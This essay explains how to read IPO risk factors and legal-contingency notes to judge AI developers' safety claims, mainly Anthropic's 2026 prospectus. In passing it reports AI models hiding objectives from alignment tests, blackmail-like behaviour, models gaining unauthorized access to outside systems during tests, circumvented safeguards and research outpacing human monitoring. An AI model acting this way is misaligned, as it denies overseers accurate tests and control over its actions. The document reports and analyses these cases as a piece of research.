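Lawyers favor long lists of risks because investors who lose money may sue if the company omitted a risk that later came true, but hardly anyone sues because a company listed too many. Warnings can also protect a company's forecasts. A 1995 law created a safe harbor that protects certain forward-looking statements from private lawsuits if the company accompanies them with "meaningful cautionary statements." Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbor, but courts give prospectuses similar protection under an older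 doctrine that a forecast is harmless if specific warnings surround it. Neither the safe harbor nor the doctrine protects false statements about the past or present.

The length of a risk factor section is weak evidence of how dangerous a company thinks its products are. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies public offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, by Mills's count, although people don't expect quantum computers to escape human control. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 38 pages of risk factors in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages, compared with 93 of 335 for Anthropic.

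Still, the lists are informative. John Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, counted risk-related words in annual reports from the first years after the 2005 change. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it, and they wrote most about the type of risk they faced. When a company disclosed more than its circumstances predicted, its share price tended to fall around the filing date, apparently because investors had learned something from the disclosure.

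That effect may have faded. Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang reported in 2019 that share prices reacted less to unexpected risk disclosures after the 2008 financial crisis, as one would expect if companies had begun padding their lists to guard against lawsuits.

### Separating specific statements from generic ones

If a sentence in a company's risk factors would still be true with a competitor's name in it, it reveals little about that company. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu automated a similar check in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016). Their software counted the names, places, dates and amounts of money in each company's risk factors and divided the total by the number of words. Share prices reacted more strongly to filings that scored higher.

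Much of Anthropic's text about its models would fail the check. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) highlighted a warning that the company's AI could "behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways," which any developer could publish about any recent model.

Anthropic was more specific about how it uses its models internally. According to Nolan, it wrote that they produce "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research, "including our safety research." These statements describe current practice. A model with a hidden flaw could pass it on to a successor it helps build. Anthropic would then rely on safety research to catch the problem, but models with the same flaw might be doing part of that research. The company acknowledged that misaligned behavior could "introduce vulnerabilities into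 our systems or into the training of future models."

People could in principle check the work, but Anthropic also warned that the pace of autonomous work alone could exceed what human reviewers can monitor, as Mills reported. If the company publicly says that humans oversee its AI-written research, a reader has reason to ask how much of it those humans read.

Anthropic's warning that it may become less able to measure its models' alignment has the widest consequences for other safety claims, because developers base many of them on test results. If a model can recognize what a test is for and hide its objectives, a good result could mean either that the model is safe or that it hid the problem. Anthropic did not say how far this has gone, but its warning is a reason to put less weight on later announcements that a new model passed its alignment tests.

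Anthropic also warned, in a passage Mills quotes, that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Ortutay found a related warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" by contributing to the company's own research.

One remedy would be to slow down, but other risk factors describe the danger of falling behind. Anthropic wrote that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would host outside evaluators on its own initiative but would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Investors thus learn that moving too fast and moving too slowly both threaten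 the business, but not which danger the managers would accept if they had to choose. A reader would need to know that to test a promise to put safety first.

A risk factor can support a safety claim by describing how acting on that claim has hurt or could hurt the business. Anthropic has said that it will not let customers use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that after the company kept to this position in a dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. This is better evidence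 than a statement of principle, because a company has no obvious reason to exaggerate such losses to people who are about to buy its shares. However, the evidence covers only two uses of the models and doesn't show how Anthropic would act in a different dispute.

### When "could" describes something that has already happened

If a company warns that something "could" happen when it already has, investors may think that it hasn't. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has decided two important cases on this point, both involving companies that now develop advanced AI.

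The first began with a software bug in Google+, Google's now-closed social network. From 2015 the bug gave outside app developers access to private profile data. Google found and fixed it in March 2018. According to shareholders who later sued, the company's legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosing the bug would attract regulators, and senior managers decided not to disclose it. Alphabet, Google's parent, had warned in its previous annual report that privacy problems could damage its business. In its next two quarterly reports, it told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug in October 2018, and the share price fell.

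A trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Ninth Circuit revived the main claims in *In re Alphabet* (2021). It held that a company can mislead investors by describing risks as entirely unrealized when some may already have come true. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the bug before filing the reports, but the court reasoned that the fix had not removed the danger to Google's reputation once people found out about the bug. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle.

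*In re Facebook* (2023) went further. Facebook, now Meta, warned in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to users' data could harm its business and reputation. Shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on millions of users. Facebook replied that its warning concerned harm to the business, and that no such harm had yet occurred. Two of the three judges ruled for the shareholders on this point, holding that presenting improper access as purely hypothetical could mislead investors even if nobody yet knew how much damage it would do. The third judge accepted Facebook's reading of the warning.

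Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard arguments on November 6, 2024. Sixteen days later the Court dismissed the appeal in a single sentence, saying it should not have taken the case. The dismissal left the Ninth Circuit's decision in place but set no rule for the rest of the country.

Other appeals courts have been more forgiving of companies. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), KFC's owner had warned of possible food safety problems when, shareholders alleged, it already knew that some of its chicken in China had failed tests for drug residues. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk factors concern the future, so investors should not treat them as reports on the present. In *Williams v. Globus Medical* (2017), a maker of surgical implants warned that losing a distributor could reduce sales, although it had already dropped one. The Third Circuit ruled for the company because the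 shareholders had not shown that sales were already suffering when the company issued the warning. Under that approach, the risk comes true when the business suffers, whereas under the Ninth Circuit's approach it can come true earlier.

The difference matters for AI because a safety incident may come long before any financial harm. Suppose a developer has lost no customers but knows that someone has stolen a copy of its model. The Third Circuit might accept a warning that theft "could hurt our business," but the Ninth Circuit probably would not. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are all headquartered in the Ninth Circuit. SpaceX is a Texas company, although investors often have some choice about where to sue.

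Lawyers have adapted by using the phrase "have in the past and may in the future," which confirms that something happened without describing what it was, when it happened or how serious it was. The table sorts Anthropic's October warnings by what the company admits in them.

| Subject | Anthropic's position in the prospectus | Has it happened? | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards against misuse | They "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" | Yes | ABC News |
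| Behavior resembling blackmail | AI models, including its own, have shown it | Yes | Mills |
| Help in making weapons | Its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could assist malicious actors | The ability exists, and the harm is a possibility | ABC News |
| Measuring alignment | Its ability to do so "may decline" | The cause exists, and the effect is a possibility | Nolan |
| Safeguards falling behind | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures | Only a possibility | Mills |
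| Harm without human involvement | AI systems "could" take harmful actions independently and at scale | Only a possibility | ABC News |

The rows that describe possibilities deserve the most suspicion, because the events they describe could already have happened. For the last row, Anthropic disclosed in the same filing that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, so readers were not left to assume that this had never happened. The row on measuring alignment is more concerning, because "may decline" would have the same defect as Facebook's warning if Anthropic's researchers had already concluded that their measurements were getting worse. Readers can look for such a conclusion in the company's system cards, the reports on model tests that it publishes with each release.

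### Comparing one version with the next

Companies copy most of their risk factors from one filing to the next, so when a sentence changes, somebody usually had a reason. The SEC's free database, EDGAR, holds every version, and a word processor can mark the differences between two of them. The most useful changes to look for are a new danger, a switch from "may" to "has," and the removal of a reassuring sentence.

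*Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, scored how closely the wording of US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 matched each company's report from a year earlier. Companies that changed their wording a lot went on to have worse share returns than companies that barely changed it, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Betting against the companies that rewrote their risk factors most, and in favor of those that rewrote them least, would have earned an investor up to 1.88% a month more than standard models predict.

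Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, so most investors had apparently missed the changes. In one of the paper's examples, which concerned product safety, the medical company Baxter changed what its February 2010 annual report said about regulators' concerns over its infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins. The shares fell sharply only that spring, when the trouble with the pumps became widely known. Software can now compare every filing within seconds, so the profits from trading on such changes have probably shrunk, but a changed sentence should be as good a sign of trouble as before.

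A recent example is Anthropic's warning that it might soon meet its safety framework's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out what the threshold requires. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities advance as far in one year as they otherwise would have in two. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that the trend, if it continued, would speed up progress further. Anthropic can also reach the threshold by building a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

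Zinner compared three versions of the paragraph on this, published over 15 days. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (Rijo and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives further details of the second version.

| Date of filing | On noticing a significant acceleration | On the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 26 | Anthropic "may not identify" one until after it has occurred | No warning that the threshold is near |
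| November 2 | It has "in the past not identified" one until afterward | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, but has not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| November 10 | The admission remains | It has met the threshold, and the sentence about current models is gone |

The middle column shows a hypothetical risk becoming an admitted fact within a week. The Alphabet and Facebook decisions encourage this kind of correction, and this one bears directly on a safety claim. Anthropic's framework is supposed to bring in stronger safeguards when progress speeds up, which works only if the company notices in time. In the November version, the company admitted that it had already failed to do so at least once, after warning in the October version only that it might.

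Zinner points out that the last column and the system card for Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, can both be true, although they look contradictory. In the system card, dated November 9, the day before the second amendment, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." That assessment concerns one model, whereas in the prospectus Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress."

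Readers still cannot judge whether the decision was right. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed the unredacted text of the section on AI-accelerated research in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had written publicly that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2." METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97, and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned against that view. In November, Anthropic relied on forecasts, some of which it withheld to avoid helping other developers. It did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

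The filing was still where the public could learn of the decision. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article that relayed a Financial Times report, did not appear until November 19, nine days after the amendment and the day the shares began trading. Anyone who compared the versions of the filing on November 10 would have known of the decision before most of the buyers.

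Securities law may have required the disclosure, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to people who would want to know that it had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. But the company may also have had another motive, since 杨 observes that such statements advertise a company's technical lead as well as warning investors that new safety constraints could slow its products. Investors may read "our research is speeding up dramatically" more as a promise than a risk. SEC staff publish their comments on a registration statement, with the company's replies, at least 20 business days after it takes effect. For Anthropic that means mid-December at the earliest, and the letters could show whether the staff asked for the new language.

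Readers can also use the amendments to decide what to look for in later filings. According to 杨, Anthropic added on November 2 that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering changes to its policies to keep humans in control. Zinner adds that once the company meets the threshold, the framework calls for "eyes on everything," which means recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for worrying behavior by staff and models. On November 10, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. If that sentence appears unchanged in the annual report due in March 2027, readers will have reason to doubt that meeting the threshold changed very much.

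Readers can also compare drafts from before October. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* described a draft that Reuters had seen in September, which had 80 pages of risks, compared with 93 in the published version. Page counts depend on layout, so the extra 13 pages prove little by themselves. But the drafts that Anthropic submitted confidentially are now public, and readers can check which warnings it added.

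### Comparing developers

These companies all build similar technology, so when one describes a danger that another omits, the difference needs an explanation. SpaceX had to cover rockets, satellites, a social network and AI in its 38 pages, which left far less room for xAI's models than Anthropic gave to Claude. Unlike Facebook's warning, SpaceX's warning about intense regulatory scrutiny of xAI, which MLex reported, concerns the present. But it is about what regulators might do to the company, so it doesn't help a reader judge whether xAI can control its models.

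Older public companies write about AI in a similar way. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot." The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% to 43%. Of all the companies, 26% mentioned AI there but not in the description of their business, which suggests that many added the warning because it was fashionable, even though they hardly used AI.

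The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies' latest reports. The sample consisted of 20 companies chosen at random, the 10 largest US technology companies, and 20 companies that had mentioned AI for the first time and only as a risk. Two of the researchers independently labeled every sentence. On average, a report contained 11 sentences on legal risks, 8 on competition, 2 on reputation and 5 on harms to society such as fraud, bias or unreliable output. None of the companies discussed dangerous capabilities, a category that covers models able to help build weapons or deceive their developers.

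Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues concluded that many of the warnings were vague and hypothetical, and that large technology companies tended to attribute harm to other people's misuse. Meta, for example, wrote that it might lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use its AI. The researchers reached these conclusions by reading the text and did not measure how generic it was, and their sample of 50 companies was small. The finding that the warnings omitted dangerous capabilities is stronger, because the sample included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

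Two of those companies were discussing dangerous capabilities in other documents at the time. On February 3, 2025, Meta published a safety framework about models that could enable catastrophic cyberattacks or help people make chemical and biological weapons. The next day, Google DeepMind updated its own framework and added measures against models that might deceive people to escape their control. Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, filed their annual reports for 2024 within a week of those dates, and neither report mentioned these dangers.

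This shows that silence in a large company's risk factors is poor evidence that its managers see no danger. It does not mean that either company hid anything, because the frameworks were public, and a danger that might someday matter greatly to the world may not yet be material to a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. The two companies kept to much the same topics in their reports for 2025, including harmful or inaccurate output, bias, copyright, privacy and security. Microsoft's report for the year to June 2025 is similar, covering flawed algorithms, biased data and harmful content.

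Anthropic's statement that its best models "have demonstrated" abilities useful to people developing weapons is unusual because it concerns the company's own products and describes what they have already done. If Google's or xAI's models perform as well as Anthropic's on the same scientific tests, they may well have similar abilities, and Google and xAI should be able to explain why they have not told investors.

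### The critics, and the problem of liability

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing presents every harm only as a risk to Anthropic. The company mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow. Much of this criticism applies to Item 105 itself. Because the rule requires companies to explain how each risk affects them and their securities, a company that follows it will describe a cyberattack on a hospital as a threat to its own reputation.

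Mowshowitz's objections are harder to blame on the rule. He argues that Anthropic treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering problems and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. He also found most of the text repetitive, but warned readers not to skip it because some parts are important.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that specific admissions are legally risky. The company warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation," as Chakravorti noted. The concern is realistic because US courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements as evidence against it. If a criminal got around Claude's safeguards and injured someone, the victim could sue, cite Anthropic's statement in a formal filing that people have circumvented its safeguards before, and argue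 that it foresaw the harm and released the model anyway. The same statement protects Anthropic against its shareholders, who cannot easily claim that nobody warned them. A lawyer drafting with both groups in mind will admit that the problem exists and leave out the details.

This explains only some of the vagueness. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports describe its models' failures in far more detail, and an injured person could use those in court just as easily, so repeating a few of the findings in the prospectus would have added little legal exposure. Fear of lawsuits from injured people also doesn't explain why a company would understate what it is willing to spend on safety, since a record of costly precautions would help its defense. A likelier reason is that Anthropic was trying to sell shares, and investors tend to pay less for a company that promises to give up revenue.

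## Reading the notes on lawsuits and possible losses

Once something has gone wrong that may cost a company money, its managers must judge whether a loss is likely and, if they can, estimate how large it will be. They report their conclusions in the notes to the accounts, usually under a heading such as "Contingencies" or "Legal Matters." In its risk factors, by contrast, a company can list a danger without deciding how likely it is.

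A loss contingency is a possible loss from something that has already happened, where future events will determine whether the loss occurs. A lawsuit over an injury is a typical example. The US rule is ASC 450-20, issued by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets US accounting standards. Listed companies in most other countries follow an international standard, IAS 37.

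The note is usually a better place to look than the separate section on legal proceedings that the SEC also requires. A company can leave routine lawsuits out of that section, along with claims for damages of up to 10% of its current assets (cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within a year).

### The US rule, step by step

The SEC's *In the Matter of General Motors Company* (2017), an enforcement order about a faulty car part, sets out the main tests, which a company applies in sequence.

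1. Decide whether the event or condition behind the loss existed by the date of the accounts. If it did not, book nothing.
2. Judge how likely a loss is. "Probable" means likely, "remote" means that the chance is slight, and "reasonably possible" covers everything in between.
3. Decide whether anyone can reasonably estimate the amount.

| Judgment | What the company books | What it discloses in the notes |
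| --- | --- | --- |
| Probable, with an estimate | Its best estimate, or the low end of the range if no amount is a better estimate than any other | Any reasonably possible loss above the amount booked, and enough about that amount to keep the accounts from misleading |
| Probable, with no estimate | Nothing | The nature of the case, and a statement that the company cannot estimate the loss |
| Reasonably possible | Nothing | The nature of the case, with an estimate or range, or a statement that the company cannot give one |
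| Remote | Nothing | Usually nothing |

An accrual is the amount a company records as an expense and a liability before it pays. FASB has never assigned percentages to the three levels of likelihood. Many accountants take "probable" to mean a chance of roughly 70% or more, but two companies facing identical lawsuits could reasonably treat them differently.

If a company settles a lawsuit in January over an injury from the previous November, and has not yet published its accounts for the year to December, it records the settlement in those accounts.

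### Dangers that have not yet caused harm

The first step excludes most of what worries AI safety researchers. The 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion accident imagined earlier might be material to investors, but the developer's accountants cannot book a loss for it because no accident has happened. The same would be true if the chance were 1 in 10. Similarly, a manufacturer with hundreds of factories can predict fairly well how many fires it will have, but it books each loss only after the fire.

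FASB had a good reason for this. Before it issued the rule in 1975, some companies set money aside for unspecified troubles in good years and released it in bad ones, which made their profits look steadier than they were.

The line is less clear for a model that is already on sale. A carmaker must consider the cost of recalling defective cars it has sold, even if most of them have hurt nobody, because the defect already exists. A serious flaw in a released model could also count as an existing condition. But a developer can often correct or withdraw a model for all its customers at once, without paying for each repair as a carmaker does, so it may have little cost to record until somebody sues.

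Some harms have not led to a lawsuit. An unasserted claim is a legal claim that someone could bring but has not. If the possible claimant has shown no sign of knowing about the claim, the company must disclose it only if it is probable that the claim will be brought and reasonably possible that the company would lose.

If one of the organizations that Anthropic's models hacked during testing demanded compensation, Anthropic would have to apply the ordinary tests for possible losses. But if another developer's model broke into a company that never noticed, the developer could reason that a victim who doesn't know will probably not sue, and leave the matter out of its notes. The rule therefore requires the least disclosure when only the developer knows about the break-in. Laws that make companies notify the victims of data breaches close part of this gap, because a notified victim is more likely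 to make a claim.

### One lawsuit under two sets of rules

Suppose that a lawsuit may cost a developer anywhere from $200 million to $1 billion, and no amount in that range is more likely than another. Under the US rule, a developer that considers a loss probable books the low end, $200 million, and discloses that it could lose up to $800 million more. Under IAS 37 it books the midpoint:

($200 million + $1 billion) ÷ 2 = $600 million

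| Judgment | US rule | IAS 37 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss probable | Books $200 million and discloses the further exposure | Books $600 million and describes the uncertainty |
| Loss reasonably possible, but not probable | Books nothing and discloses the range | Books nothing and discloses the case, with an estimate if practicable |
| Loss remote | Normally neither books nor discloses anything | Neither books nor discloses anything |

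If the developer later settles for $700 million, it takes a further loss of $500 million under US rules but only $100 million under IAS 37. A $200 million accrual in US accounts may therefore be the minimum estimate of the loss rather than the amount managers expect to pay.

The word "probable" also means different things under IAS 37 and US rules. Under IAS 37 it means more likely than not, so a developer with a 60% chance of losing a lawsuit would normally book a loss, but under US rules the developer might not.

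Unlike the US rule, IAS 37 lets a company withhold details, in "extremely rare cases," that would seriously prejudice its position in a dispute. The company must still describe the dispute in general terms, state that it has withheld information, explain why, and book any loss that meets the tests. US companies can disclose almost as little by stating that they cannot estimate the loss, but then a reader cannot tell whether the company is withholding an estimate or has not made one.

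The exemption could matter for the developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which are listed in Hong Kong and report under international standards. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax for copyright infringement in September 2025.

### Anthropic's copyright settlement

Real lawsuits can have a much wider range of outcomes than the invented one. In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. The company had downloaded millions of files from two pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training models on books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. The next month he let the authors also sue on behalf of other rightsholders.

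Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, according to the authors' lawyers in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). That implies about 500,000 works. IPWatchdog's *Anthropic to Pay Largest Publicly Reported Copyright Settlement in History* (2025) says $3,000 was four times the ordinary legal minimum, so the minimum is $750. The maximum, for willful infringement, is $150,000.

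500,000 × $750 = $375 million

500,000 × $150,000 = $75 billion

Earlier estimates were higher. Fortune (2025) reported possible damages of up to $1 trillion, roughly the maximum for seven million works, and quoted law professor Ed Lee on the potential for "business-ending liability." Anthropic told a court it felt "inordinate pressure" to settle.

If Anthropic had judged a loss probable before the settlement but had no best estimate for those 500,000 works, the US rule would have led it to book $375 million, a quarter of what it agreed to pay. The midpoint of the range is almost $38 billion, but IAS 37 would not have required Anthropic to book that much, because the midpoint method applies only when every amount in the range is equally likely.

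The $1.5 billion settlement was larger than Anthropic's revenue for the quarter in which it announced the terms, which Rijo put at $1.382 billion. A year later, the company was taking in $1.5 billion about every eight days. As a developer grows, the cost of the same mistake shrinks relative to its revenue, so the mistake becomes easier to leave out of the notes.

The case shows Anthropic taking a legal shortcut to save time and money, but not whether Claude is dangerous. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, Deven Desai, a professor at Georgia Tech, put the average price of a book at about $20 and said, "They should've just bought them." At that price, 500,000 books would have cost about $10 million. Investors who relied on public accounts would not have learned of the problem until October 2026, some five years after the first downloads,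 because Anthropic published no accounts before then.

Other copyright suits against Anthropic continue. Music publishers sued in January 2026 for more than $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. Hong (2026) reports in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* that Sony and Warner followed with a suit over "tens of thousands" of songs, seeking up to $150,000 for each pirated song and $25,000 for each removal of copyright information. The $3 billion equals 20,000 times $150,000. A plaintiff can produce a headline figure like this by multiplication alone, so it is no guide to what the company's managers expect to lose.

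In its prospectus, Anthropic argued that its use of training data is fair use and wrote that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how certain copyright doctrines apply to AI training (reproduced in the newsletter ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). When the law is unsettled, a company can more easily justify calling a loss reasonably possible rather than probable, or impossible to estimate.

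### SpaceX and the Grok images

SpaceX's accounts show a clearer link between a model's behavior and a recorded loss. Around the start of 2026, users got xAI's Grok chatbot to produce nonconsensual sexualized images of real people. SpaceX disclosed in its May 2026 prospectus that authorities in the United States and other countries were investigating allegations that Grok had produced sexualized images of apparent minors, and that the company faced several class actions, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

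Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* reports that the company had also booked about $530 million for probable litigation losses, tied in part to complaints about these images. SpaceX warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have looser safeguards, increased its legal and regulatory risk.

An accrual is stronger evidence than a risk factor. To record one, SpaceX's managers had to conclude that losses were likely, and companies going public have a strong incentive to avoid recording unnecessary expenses. The disclosure also came within about five months of the scandal, which is quick for a legal note. However, the press had already covered the images in detail, so the disclosure mainly added that SpaceX expected to pay.

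SpaceX did not divide the total between Grok and its other legal troubles, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it expected to pay over Grok (*SpaceX IPO Filing Names Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Litigation Risk*). Its first quarterly report, in August, also gave only a total, $354 million for losses "that are probable and reasonably estimable" (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). It described disputes over privacy, patents and Grok's images, among others (Swift, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, 2026).

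The total had fallen by about $176 million, or a third, since the prospectus. SpaceX might have paid some claims, won some cases or lowered its estimates. IAS 37 would have required it to publish a table separating payments from amounts it no longer expected to need, but US rules don't require one for lawsuits.

### Lawsuits over deaths and self-harm

The lawsuits most relevant to safety are the hardest to find in public accounts. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. More families then sued OpenAI, and one lawsuit that December also named Microsoft.

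Neither OpenAI nor Character.AI publishes accounts. Alphabet and Microsoft do, but such cases are tiny relative to the rest of their business. Alphabet's policy is to disclose a reasonably possible loss when it can estimate one, according to its 2025 note, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*. But the duty covers only material losses. If each death cost Alphabet $10 million (an invented figure), it would take more than 2,000 deaths to reach 5% of its annual revenue. A few deaths could still matter to investors if they threatened an important product, but the legal matters for which Alphabet's accounts give a figure tend to be very large. In mid-2026, for example, it recorded a $1.5 billion damages award to the price-comparison site PriceRunner in a competition case.

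Microsoft has for years reported the total it has booked for legal matters and the total further loss it considers reasonably possible. Readers cannot tell how much of either total relates to any single AI case. Meta's notes have discussed at length the lawsuits alleging that its social networks harm young people, but those cases mainly concern its apps rather than its AI models.

Court files contain far more information than these notes. The Raine family alleged in its complaint that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, and that the company never cut off the conversations. OpenAI disputes that it is responsible for his death. The allegation is much more useful for checking a claim about safeguards than any figure in an accounting note, because it concerns what one safeguard did in one case. A legal note may therefore be most useful as an index, giving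 readers the names of the cases and courts they need to look up the complaints and rulings. A settlement often cuts off this source of information, because the evidence never reaches a trial.

### How often companies warn investors in time

A few researchers have tested the rule by starting with companies that suffered large legal losses and reading what those companies had disclosed beforehand. Rosemond Desir, Kirsten Fanning and Ray Pfeiffer did this in *Are Revisions to SFAS No. 5 Needed?* (2010), whose title refers to the 1975 rule, and work from the 1980s used a similar method. These studies generally found that companies often mentioned a lawsuit before it ended but seldom gave a figure for the possible loss, and that many recorded no loss in their accounts until they lost the case or settled.

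This does not prove that the companies broke the rule, which lets them state that they cannot estimate a loss. Because the method starts with losses, it also misses the lawsuits that companies disclosed and then won, so it cannot show how often companies pay nothing in the cases they disclose. But it does show that the absence of an accrual is weak evidence that a company will not have to pay.

### Why two attempts at fuller disclosure failed

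Investors had complained for years that they first learned the size of a legal loss when the company announced a settlement. In June 2008 FASB proposed that companies disclose the amount each plaintiff demanded or, if the plaintiff stated no amount, the company's best estimate of the maximum loss. Companies would also have had to disclose cases where the chance of loss was remote, if these might be resolved within a year and could have a severe impact. A table would have shown changes in the total booked for legal losses.

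Companies and their lawyers objected strongly. A plaintiff who learned that a company had booked $200 million for a case would be unlikely to settle for $150 million. Jurors might treat the accrual as an admission of guilt. Lawyers also feared that auditors would need to see confidential legal advice to check the new figures, and that a court might then make the company give it to its opponents. If the disclosures led to larger settlements, shareholders, whom the rule was supposed to help, would bear the cost.

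FASB issued a revised proposal in July 2010. It no longer asked companies to predict their maximum loss and relied more on facts that plaintiffs already had, such as the damages claimed in court papers. It still required the table from public companies, and disclosure of some cases where a severe loss was only a remote possibility. FASB received hundreds of letters, most of them opposing the proposal, and abandoned the project in July 2012. By then, SEC staff were pressing companies to follow the existing rule more closely.

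The companies' fear is reasonable when one lawsuit dominates the accounts, as the authors' suit would have dominated Anthropic's in 2025. A sudden increase in a published table would have revealed the company's assessment to the other side. The fear is much less reasonable for a company with hundreds of cases. After pressure from the SEC, JPMorgan Chase and other large banks began to publish a single range for all their reasonably possible losses beyond what they had booked, which gives investors some information but reveals little to any one plaintiff. The objection is also weak against the 2010 proposal to repeat figures from court papers, since the plaintiffs wrote many of those papers.

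For AI safety, the 2008 version would have helped most with lawsuits that could destroy a developer but that its managers thought they would almost certainly win. Neither version would have required developers to disclose anything about a dangerous model that had not yet harmed anyone.

### How a safety defect failed to reach GM's accountants

A company cannot judge a possible loss if the people who prepare its accounts don't know about the problem. General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting off power steering and power brakes and sometimes preventing the airbags from inflating. The defect was linked to 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to JURIST's *General Motors complies with SEC order over accounting failures in defect case* (2017).

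According to the SEC's order, a GM engineer told his supervisor in early April 2012 that the switch was a probable cause of the airbag failures. The supervisor told a senior manager and a company lawyer the same day. The accountants responsible for recall costs did not learn of the problem until about 19 months later.

During that time, a lawyer suing GM over a crash produced evidence in April 2013 that a part of the switch differed between model years. An expert hired by GM confirmed the difference in July, and the supplier's documents proved it in October. The accountants learned of the likely recall in November and booked about $41 million for it in December. On February 7, 2014, GM told regulators it was recalling 619,122 vehicles. The lawyer thus had important evidence about the defect months before GM's accountants knew about it.

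This could happen without anyone hiding anything, because the accountants relied on an "Emerging Issues List." GM added a problem to the list only when it reached the committees that decided on recalls. By then, GM generally considered a recall probable and its cost estimable. The accountants could use the list to decide when to book a loss, but problems were added too late for them to consider whether a loss was reasonably possible and needed disclosure. In 2014 GM changed the process so that the accountants received information earlier and did not depend on the list.

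The SEC charged GM with inadequate internal accounting controls, the procedures meant to record transactions and losses correctly. It did not find that GM's accounts were materially wrong. After tax, the $41 million was less than 0.7% of GM's net income for 2013. GM paid $1 million, less than 0.03% of that income, without admitting or denying the findings.

The $41 million covered only the estimated cost of recalling three models. GM later paid about $594 million to injured people and the families of those who died, and $900 million to settle a criminal case.

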